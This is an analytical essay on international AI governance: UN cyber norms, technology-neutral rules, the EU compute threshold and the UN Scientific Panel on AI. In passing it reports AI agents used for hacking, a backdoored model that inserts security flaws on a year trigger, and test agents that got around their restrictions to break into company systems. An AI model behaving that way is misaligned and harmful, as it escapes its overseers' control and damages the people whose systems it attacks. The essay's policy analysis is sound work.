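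Their model works best for the risk they chose to study, which is deliberate misuse of AI, mainly for hacking. The report sets aside AI malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Cyber policy has developed in a field where victims can usually rebuild, so governments have been able to learn from failures. That experience is a poor guide to loss of control over AI. Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies also supported and contributed to the project, which may have made its authors more confident that AI-based defences would keep up.

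*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a survey of European specialists, gives some further support to the patient view. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to find disagreements among experts as well as common ground. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in one or both rounds, mostly academics, officials and think-tank staff. They broadly agreed that AI rules' survival will depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail. They also thought that the most desirable policies, such as a larger role for citizens, were less likely to happen.

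If the panelists are right, agreeing on a text a year sooner matters less than making sure somebody applies it. But they were discussing EU law, which authorities and courts can enforce, unlike voluntary UN norms. The panel was also small, included almost nobody from industry, and answered before most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Only 18% expected extreme risks to society within twenty years, while 36% expected transformative effects. Their greatest worries for democratic societies were concentrated power, disinformation and discrimination, which tend to grow gradually and leave governments some time to respond.

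### Sorting the problems

The same delay of several years can therefore have very different effects:

| Problem for governments to agree on | Effect of delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the release of a model that could help cause mass deaths | Fatal | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Limits on building AI that people may be unable to control | Fatal if someone builds it first | There may be no chance to correct the mistake |
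| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Costly now, potentially fatal | The risk grows as armed forces adopt such systems, and one error could start a war |
| Sharing warnings and defensive tools with countries that lack them | Costly | Attacks continue, but help is still useful when it arrives |
| Common methods for testing models and reporting incidents | Costly | Governments lose evidence that they could have used to act sooner |
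| Concentration of power in a few AI companies | Costly, and harder to reverse each year | Economies come to depend on those companies |
| Improving the existing directory of crisis contacts | Mostly harmless | A basic version already works |
| Repeating that international law applies to AI-assisted attacks | Harmless | States have accepted since 2013 that it applies in cyberspace |

Some of these judgements depend on what others do in the meantime. Slow agreement on AI hacking ability is only costly as long as developers keep their strongest models under control and defenders use the time to repair software. If an equally capable model became freely available before those repairs were made, many more attackers could break into hospitals and power grids, and poorly protected countries would suffer most.

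In the first two rows, a single developer or government could cause the harm, so a fast agreement helps only if it includes the few actors able to take the irreversible step.

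## Do general norms that name no technology stay useful?

Governments that need a decade to agree on a norm have good reason to write one that won't go out of date. The eleven cyber norms of 2015 name no type of software or attack, and in July 2026 Switzerland gave that generality as its reason for not wanting new norms on AI. Switzerland was largely right about attacks by states, because a government that cripples another country's hospitals breaches the norms whether it uses human hackers or AI. But the norms don't specify which AI systems are too dangerous to release, and parts of them rest on assumptions that no longer hold once software can act by itself.

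### What does "technology-neutral" mean?

A technology-neutral norm describes conduct or effects without naming a technology. Lawyers have long recommended such norms for digital technology, but Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that they used "technology-neutral" in several different senses. According to Craig in *Technological Neutrality*, Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, distinguished uses of the term that concern a rule's purpose, its consequences and the way legislators draft it.

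Neutral wording, equal treatment and durability are different properties of a UN norm. A norm has neutral wording if it names no technology, gives equal treatment if it does not favour one technology over another that does the same job, and is durable if it keeps working as technology changes.

A rule that names no technology can still be unfair or become outdated. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of junk faxes and junk emails. Because their costs differ, a law that treats them fairly may have to name faxes and restrict them more. An 1872 California law became outdated even though it named no technology. It presumed that a child born to a wife living with her husband was his, unless he was impotent, and so assumed that nobody could test for paternity. Blood tests were used as evidence in paternity cases from the 1930s, but California did not change the rule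 to allow for them until 1980.

Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show how a rule can become too general to be useful. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favours one device. A law requiring cars to stop within a certain distance treats all brakes equally, but it would disadvantage a future car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law that everyone must act to preserve human life would cover any future car, but no manufacturer would design a safer one because of it. She advises writing rules at the most general level at which they still have a practical effect.

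The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that governments should regulate the changes AI causes in society rather than the software itself. According to Rayón-Viña's *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026), Maas divides AI into four levels: computing techniques, the capabilities they produce, how people use those capabilities, and the effects on society. A rule about effects should outlast a rule about techniques, since many techniques can have the same effect. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) adds that this approach helps governments judge when AI calls for a new rule.

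UN diplomats have mostly written norms about effects. UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference 2021* (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends keeping a technology-neutral approach that focuses on the effects of malicious use. In July 2025, states also noted in their final UN report that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". That claim is about technology rather than rules, so a government could consider some AI systems inherently dangerous and still prefer norms that name no technology.

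### The eleven norms in plain words

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends that states should:

- (a) work together to make digital technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices;
- (b) consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to know who was responsible;
- (c) not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
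- (d) help one another to deal with terrorists and criminals online;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or support others who do;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond when a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
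- (j) encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share remedies;
- (k) not attack other countries' computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The norms do not single out any digital tool, but they cover only states' use of information and communications technology. They would not apply to an AI system that helped someone design a pathogen, unless hacking was also involved. They also address governments rather than the companies that build most frontier AI.

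### Four norms and AI agents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model as an agent to target about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The case is a useful test of the norms because people were still in charge but did little of the hacking.

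Norm (c), on territory, derives from the legal principle of due diligence, according to UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023). Under guidance the United Nations published in 2021, a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or is warned of one in good faith, should take reasonable steps to stop it. States are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. This still makes sense if the attacker is an AI agent, because the host state can act on a warning without knowing what kind of software is running on the servers.

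It is less clear whose territory counts. Someone in one country can direct an agent that runs on a company's servers in a second country and attacks a hospital in a third. Diplomats usually invoke the norm against countries that shelter hackers, but it could equally apply to the United States or any other country that hosts AI models. The company might notice the misuse long before its government did, and the guidance does not settle whether a company's knowledge counts as the state's. In the usual legal sense, an internationally wrongful act is one for which a state is responsible, so if an agent caused damage that nobody had ordered, there might be no such act to stop.

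The assumption of human speed fails here. Under the guidance, the victim notifies the host state, which acknowledges receipt and helps find out what happened. An AI agent could finish an attack, or move to servers in another country, before an official had read the message. The norm would still give the victim grounds to complain, but it would not prevent the harm.

Norm (f), against damaging critical infrastructure, is the easiest to apply to AI because it concerns the damage rather than the weapon. The 2021 guidance lists healthcare, energy, water, finance and elections among its examples and lets each state decide what else is critical. A state could therefore add the data centres that run its public services without any change to the norm.

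The word "intentionally" makes the norm hard to apply when an AI agent causes the damage. Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent to copy files from a power company, and the agent shuts down a control system to avoid detection, though no official chose to damage anything. The norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" infrastructure, but the wording leaves open whether the impairment must be intentional too. The norm rests on the assumption that people acting for a state choose the target and the means. This assumption held fairly well in the case Anthropic reported, because people still made the main decisions, but it weakens as agents make more of them. The guidance does encourage states to put their own operations under "comprehensive review and oversight", which a government could reasonably take to include limits on what its AI agents may do without approval.

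Norm (i), on supply chains, applies to much of AI. A model with a secret backdoor is a product with a harmful hidden function. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations reported training a model with such a backdoor. It wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The 2021 guidance recommends measures that would apply to such a model, including independent certification and bans on harmful hidden functions.

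But under the same norm, states should seek to prevent the spread of "malicious ICT tools", and there is no agreement on whether a general-purpose model that can hack is one. Defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. The norm also assumes that a person wrote the malicious tool or planted the hidden function. A dangerous ability that a model picks up in training may go unnoticed even though nobody deliberately concealed it.

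Norm (j) encourages people who find a security flaw to report it responsibly, which usually means telling the software's maker before telling the public. This makes just as much sense when an AI system finds the flaw. The guidance stresses fixing flaws quickly and suggests that governments protect researchers from prosecution. It is much less definite about flaws that a government's own agencies find, saying that states "could consider" setting up a policy for handling them. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI to find thousands of flaws and keep them all secret without clearly breaching the norm.

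The usual practice for disclosing software flaws also rests on the weak assumption that people find and report them at human speed. Many researchers give a software maker about ninety days to repair a flaw before they publish it, which works if few other people are likely to find it in the meantime. If attackers have similar AI models, they may find it within days. AI can also produce more reports than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software can read. The norm remains useful despite both problems, but the customary deadlines that put it into practice probably won't.

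### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general ban with lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the strongest precedent for relying on general wording. Its negotiators knew that chemists would invent new poisons, so they combined a general ban with lists of named chemicals.

The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or research on protection, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A hospital may keep a small amount of a dangerous drug, but an army couldn't plausibly justify tonnes of nerve agent as medical research.

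Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals and families of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. The strictest schedule covers substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of these in total. A poison that appears on none of the lists can still be a chemical weapon, because the lists do not define what counts as one.

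The difference mattered in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Soviet chemists had secretly developed these agents from the 1970s, and the schedules did not include them, but the convention still banned their use as weapons. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but neither government could argue that the attack was legal because the agent was unlisted. Chlorine is also on no schedule, because industry uses so much of it, yet international inspectors treated its use as a weapon in Syria as a breach.

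The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The convention's members accepted additions from both in November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The general ban had covered the poison from the start, but the specific duties to declare it began 27 months after the attack.

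General wording did not prevent every dispute. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages. More than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed about whether the exception covered such gases, and interpreting it took nineteen years, compared with just over two for updating the list. In December 2021, the members declared by majority vote that aerosol use of such chemicals in law enforcement was inconsistent with the convention.

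The Chemical Weapons Convention supports technology-neutral norms for AI, but less strongly than it first appears, because it is binding, has an organisation with inspectors and laboratories, and relies on physical quantities to judge intent. A tonne of nerve agent is suspicious, but AI has no equivalent. The same copy of a model can be used to review a hospital's software or to attack it, so inspectors who found it on a server would learn little about its owner's plans.

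### The EU's computing-power threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known example of the opposite approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

The EU adopted the threshold because a more neutral approach had left a gap. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, for example in hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people could use the model behind it for almost anything. Ojanen (2025) recounts in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that France, Germany and Italy at first resisted special duties for such models, arguing that the Act regulates "the application of AI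 and not the technology as such". Ojanen concludes that naming general-purpose models made the Act more durable, since it would otherwise have missed the most important development in the field. Neutral wording can also go out of date if it assumes that every system has one intended use.

The number itself has aged faster than the category. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that computing power may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows why. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses in its calculations) and each token of training text:

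6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

These are DeepSeek's figures for the model it built R1 on. The total is about a third of the EU threshold, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on math and programming tests. R1 also reasons at length before it answers. The computing power a model uses while answering can improve its results considerably, but the EU's count leaves it out.

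The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it is hard to say whether it should raise or lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations would need only a quarter as many two years later. Lowering the threshold to catch that model would also bring in many weaker models trained less efficiently. Raising it to concentrate on the frontier would miss more of the capable models.

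The Act has some protection against this. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter class on other grounds. The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, called the method imperfect but the best then available. It is easy to apply, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold therefore remains a reasonable first filter for very large models, but it is a poor measure of danger and was never a good way to find small models with dangerous abilities.

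CERRE identifies a deeper problem that no change to the number would solve. The Act assumes a fairly simple chain in which one company builds a model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. In practice, developers train models on other models' outputs, modify open-weight models and combine several models in one product. *Flip or Flop?* (Larsson and Hildén, 2025) treats the rules for systemic-risk models as a case of the pacing problem. Favaretto Salvador (2026) cites warnings that new rules can be obsolete before they are final.

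### Who decides what a general norm means?

General norms may last only because they decide so little. Governments can all agree to protect critical infrastructure if each remains free to decide what that requires. According to a thesis at the European University Institute, technology-neutral regulation simply delegates the power to decide what the law contains. On this view, who receives that power matters more than the wording.

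Judges in a Canadian copyright case agreed on a general principle but reached opposite conclusions when they applied it. The *Globe and Mail* newspaper had put its articles into an electronic database, and freelance writers argued that it needed their permission. Craig recounts that in 2006 all the judges of the Supreme Court accepted that copyright law should be neutral between media. The majority found that the database reproduced individual articles rather than the newspaper, which supported the writers. The minority compared the database to stacking old editions on a shelf. The court's vote at least settled the case.

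Courts can also keep an old rule useful. Leenes describes how the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a provision protecting property covered electricity, based on the provision's purpose and because people can control, transfer and accumulate electricity much like other assets. Bennett Moses argues that laws survive technological change mainly because of institutions such as courts and expert agencies. Judges can interpret a rule in light of its purpose, and agencies can update details faster than a legislature. She doubts that clever drafting could ever replace these institutions.

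No UN court or agency can give the cyber norms a binding interpretation. Each government interprets them for itself, and a government that has broken a norm is likely to interpret it in a way that permits what it did. The objection is therefore stronger at the UN than in domestic law.

Defenders of general norms reply that states can update the norms' meaning without reopening the text, and they have some evidence. The 2021 guidance drew on the pandemic to explain that the infrastructure norms protect healthcare. The 2025 report's discussion of norm (i), whose text states had not changed in ten years, covers hacking tools that companies sell to governments and others. The report also encourages makers of digital products to put security ahead of getting to market quickly, advice that applies directly to AI developers.

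This kind of updating is still slow when it goes through a consensus body. States took six years to agree on detailed guidance for the norms, and they have not yet finished the voluntary checklist. A national statement is much faster. A government could announce next week that it will treat a warning about an AI agent on its cloud servers as notice under norm (c), and that its own AI agents will not enter hospital networks. Other governments might copy the statement, and if enough did, it would become the normal reading. But rival governments might publish conflicting readings and each cite its own.

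On balance, the reply succeeds where states share a purpose and disagree only about details, as they do over hospitals. It is much weaker where they dispute the purpose. For example, national statements have not brought governments to agree on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, and AI agents make that question more urgent but no easier to answer.

### What a general norm cannot do for frontier AI

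Some problems need a new rule, however well an old one is worded. For example, no reading of the law on horse-drawn carriages would have produced a railway signalling system. Bennett Moses lists the need for new rules as one of four ways technology causes trouble for law. The others are uncertainty, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolescence.

For frontier AI, the missing rule is usually a test or a limit. Norm (i) could support an argument against publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, but it doesn't set the level of skill at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. A usable limit would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and how much computing power the model may use on each attempt. The amount of computing power can decide the result, as it does in AISI's hacking tests. The limit would also need someone to run the test and someone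 with the authority to stop a release.

The cyber norms don't give a government the authority to stop a company from training or publishing a powerful model. The 2015 report states that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything that is "otherwise consistent with international law", and no general rule of international law forbids either activity. A government could ban either one under its own law and cite the norms in support, but its authority would come from the domestic law.

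A precise limit on hacking ability would also go out of date quickly. A limit that covered only one or two models when talks began might cover dozens by the time they ended, including some that anyone could download. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by separating its permanent ban from its lists of chemicals, which can be changed, and it has inspectors to apply both. The cyber norms contain only general rules, with no such lists or inspectors.

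## Can a standing scientific panel keep governments informed in time?

Governments need to know what current AI systems can do to apply a general norm sensibly or recognise when a limit is out of date. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to inform them. Its 40 members wrote their first report in about six weeks, which is extremely fast for the UN. But the Panel summarises existing research, so it is better at spreading knowledge among governments than at discovering dangers first. It also has no say in what governments agree to do.

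### Forty experts and no government approval

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the Panel's mandate, which excludes military AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Each year they must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe evidence and options but may not tell governments what to do. They present it at the Global Dialogue. Between reports they can issue shorter thematic briefs on subjects of their choice, and their two co-chairs can take questions from the Assembly up to twice a year.

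Governments do not approve the text of reports by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members settle the wording among themselves, and the Panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 describes the result as a broad consensus in which nobody has to endorse every point, which is looser than consensus among diplomats.

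Some governments had wanted more control over the panel's membership. Under a May 2025 draft, summarised in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a committee of twenty would have appointed the members, and states would have elected half of that committee. In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends all 40 members and the Assembly appoints them.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the first report

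On 22 September 2024, world leaders agreed to create the Panel, in a declaration called the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats took eleven months to settle the terms, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries then applied to serve on the Panel.

The Assembly appointed the 40 members, two of them American, on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, which went 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, saying he or she had close links to Russian state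 institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American objection caused almost no delay because the General Assembly could vote. Supporters could outvote the United States and still have a working panel, since a body that only provides information doesn't need every government to obey it.

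The Panel first met on 3 March and elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report came 21 months after the Compact, and the Panel had no members for nearly 17 of those months. The best argument for making such a body permanent is that its next report does not have to wait for another resolution and another search for members.

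Two thematic briefs have appeared since then. The first, released on 21 September, covered AI agents and the risk of losing control over them. The second, released in late November just before an AI safety summit in Barbados, covered how countries can build their own AI capabilities.

### How older scientific panels work

The obvious models for the Panel are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares them with the new Panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). In both older panels, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the text.

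A closer comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and for which Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Planning for the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out in February 2026. According to a summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts wrote the report's 220 pages and cited 1,451 references. A year between reports was too long for some topics, so the writers also published two short "key updates" in October and November 2025.

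| Body | Time for a main report | Role of governments | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | 6–7 years | Help set questions, review drafts | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | About 3 years | Help set questions, review drafts | Governments approve the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | About 1 year, with shorter updates | More than 30 countries nominate advisers | The writers |
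| Scientific Panel | 1 year, with thematic briefs | Appoint the members, hear updates | The members |

The IPCC also writes special reports between its main ones, but even these are slow by the standards of AI. In December 2015 governments asked it for a report on global warming of 1.5°C, which it delivered in October 2018.

The time between reports largely determines how old the evidence is when governments use it. If the newest figures are a months old at publication and a new report appears every T months, their average age over the cycle is a + T/2 months. The Panel's July report used figures up to the end of May, so a is about 1, and with yearly reports the average age is seven months. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow almost fourfold in that time. With six and a half years between reports, the average age would be at least 39 months, long enough for nearly eleven doublings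 at the same rate. That interval works for climate assessments because the climate changes slowly enough for a five-year-old assessment to remain useful.

### How a snapshot ages

Even a report with month-old figures dates quickly. The July report includes results from Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The model used tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a delegate who quoted the UN report's 45% in December would still give a badly outdated picture.

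The July report's score for FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also went out of date, though the change is easier to miss. The report gives a top score of 88%, and by September models had reached 94%, as the writer Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The share of problems that the best model failed had halved, from 12% to 6%. With so few problems left, the test can't measure much further progress, and the next report will need a harder one.

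Other findings have lasted better:

| In the July 2026 report | By the end of November 2026 | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2%, with tools | Badly |
| Top score of 88% on FrontierMath | 94% | Badly, and the test is nearly used up |
| Length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months | METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months | Fairly well, though slightly too slow |
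| If that trend continues, agents will "soon" do tasks that take programmers days or weeks | GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a working week | Came true within five months |
| Safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities | The Panel repeated the warning in September | Well |

The scores went out of date fastest because they describe one moment. The estimated growth rate remained useful because a reader who applied it to the report's figures would have expected roughly what happened. A panel that reports once a year could therefore help governments most by giving each figure's date, its recent rate of change and a warning of how soon it is likely to be obsolete.

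The Panel's members acknowledge that any snapshot in this field "requires a commitment to revision", and they plan to update the report during the year. But the two briefs so far do not update the July figures, because each covers a separate subject. For many governments the second brief may be more useful than new test scores, because its advice should stay relevant through several generations of frontier models. The Panel found that countries can adapt open models to local needs at modest cost, and that spending on data has the highest reuse value but is currently the scarcest, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

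### Does the Panel give early warning?

Under the Panel's mandate, its members synthesise existing research and do not run their own tests, so they can't know about a danger until a company, laboratory or government institute has reported it. The Panel's record so far is therefore more modest than the UN's description of it as an "early-warning system" suggests.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether the Panel can keep governments informed in time. The Panel discussed the model in a text box in its July report, 85 days after Anthropic announced it. This account added little for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

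The first thematic brief was somewhat faster. It concerned an incident between May and July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published its analysis about two months after the incident ended. By then both companies had disclosed what happened, and METR had investigated independently, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* acknowledges. The Panel added a comparison with wider research and with practices in aviation and nuclear power. This work is necessary because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

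The Panel more plausibly shortens the delay for countries that are not already well informed. Its members found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government without a testing institute can now read the same assessment as everyone else on the same day. The second brief also describes a risk that English-speaking testers could easily miss. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

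Two months is quick compared with the cyber talks, where states took about a year after the attack on Costa Rica to name ransomware as a threat. But governments made that statement, while the brief commits only the 40 people who wrote it.

### What speed costs

The Panel saved time mainly by skipping the long rounds of review that the climate and biodiversity panels require. Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The first brief came out as an "advance unedited version" in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, with a promise to post corrected versions at the same address.

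Fifteen days after the Panel's July report appeared, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel blames harm primarily on decisions about design and deployment. Diplomats reuse agreed wording for years, so a hastily written definition could end up in many later texts. A round of outside comments before publication might have caught the inconsistency.

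The first brief also drew a detailed attack within fifteen days. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated a failure of security and company oversight as a mystery about the model. They object to wording that suggests the agents had motives, such as the claim that they "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit. They would have put legal liability first, because governments can hold a company responsible for damage without settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

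The criticism is partly fair. The brief includes a note that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and imply no human-like mind, but its wording is not always that careful. The critics overstate their case on responsibility. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the "immediate lesson". The brief also discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused the damage and the possibility of losses too large for one firm to pay. The disagreement is about emphasis, and longer review would probably not have removed it.

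The faster process also makes the findings easier for governments to reject. A government that has reviewed a climate summary line by line finds it awkward to reject the findings later. No government has approved the AI report, so any of them can dismiss it as the opinion of 40 individuals. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and choosing its members during the negotiations over its design, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way.

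Government approval does not guarantee support either. Governments have found it harder to approve climate summaries as the subject has become more political, and in January 2026 the United States announced it was leaving both the climate and the biodiversity panels. It voted against the AI panel a month later, so a right of approval might have let Washington delay the July report without making it accept the findings.

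Leaving governments out also does not entirely remove the effects of consensus. At the launch, Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic United Nations transcript, because 40 people had to agree and the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. The report is therefore best read as a cautious estimate, especially on severe risks. A panel can limit this problem by publishing its disagreements, which the cyber working group's members refused to do in 2021. In the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), diplomats and experts who discussed the Panel shortly before its appointment recommended publishing disagreements and explaining the assumptions behind each view.

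### Rules the Assembly did not write

The Assembly set no rules for how the Panel should draft reports, handle comments or settle disputes. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on these rules and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such matters.

The omission probably saved months, since a negotiation over procedures could have dragged on like the cyber working group's dispute over who could attend. But it also means that if the Panel's members split over a finding that embarrasses a powerful state, critics can attack how they reached it as well as the finding itself. Britain saw this risk on the day the members were appointed and urged them to agree on procedures and publish them. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their four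 main complaints.

A related dispute concerned staff. Several UN agencies compete for work on AI, and member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN maintains that the secretariat supports the Panel without directing its scientific work. Published procedures would make that claim easier to check.

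### Company employees and company data

By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution bars UN employees from the Panel but not employees of AI developers. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must continue to do so throughout their term. No more than two members may come from the same organisation.

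Four people can't control a panel of forty, and they probably understand frontier systems better than most of their colleagues. But when members look for the minimum they can all accept, a few may be able to soften a sentence about their employers without anyone outside noticing. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the Panel chose a serious failure at OpenAI as the subject of its first brief.

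The Panel's dependence on company data is a bigger problem, and replacing those four members would not solve it. The Panel has no power to demand test results, inspect a model or question a developer's staff. For the September brief, it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed and on METR's investigation. Even outside investigators may be able to publish only part of what they see, as METR found at Anthropic.

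The gap in the evidence may widen. The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. This is sensible for safety, but fewer independent researchers can then test the most capable systems, so the Panel has less published work to summarise. A government that requires developers to report dangerous test results could help fill the gap by sharing some of them. The United States, which voted against the Panel, and China are best placed to do so.

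The Panel also has little money of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources and encouraged governments, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed publicly. AI companies could therefore help fund a body that assesses their products, and disclosure would not remove that conflict of interest.

### From evidence to agreement

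Better evidence may do little to speed up agreement, and climate policy is the clearest precedent. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It took another twenty years for nearly all countries to pledge to address their emissions under the Paris Agreement, and global carbon dioxide emissions were still higher in 2024 than in 2015. Governments kept disagreeing about who should pay and who should cut first, even after scientists had told them what was happening.

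The disputes over AI are similar. Ressa said national differences were not the hardest part of writing the report, because experts from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. The experts included members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, whose governments disagree about whether the UN should deal with AI governance at all, a question that no test result can settle.

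The separation between evidence and policy is deliberate. At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the members' ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that policy prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, where the Global Dialogue held its first meeting. But the Dialogue has no power to regulate, and the meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary noting that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

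Delegates in Geneva also received the report only five days before the meeting. The UN's page offers the full text only in English and French, with an executive summary in all six official languages. A small delegation could hardly have read the report, consulted its government and changed its position before the opening speeches.

The next Dialogue gives governments a better chance because it has a more definite task. It is due to meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Before then, the co-chairs are supposed to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact scheduled for September 2027. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij of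 New York University proposes that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide both the consultations and the meeting's structure.

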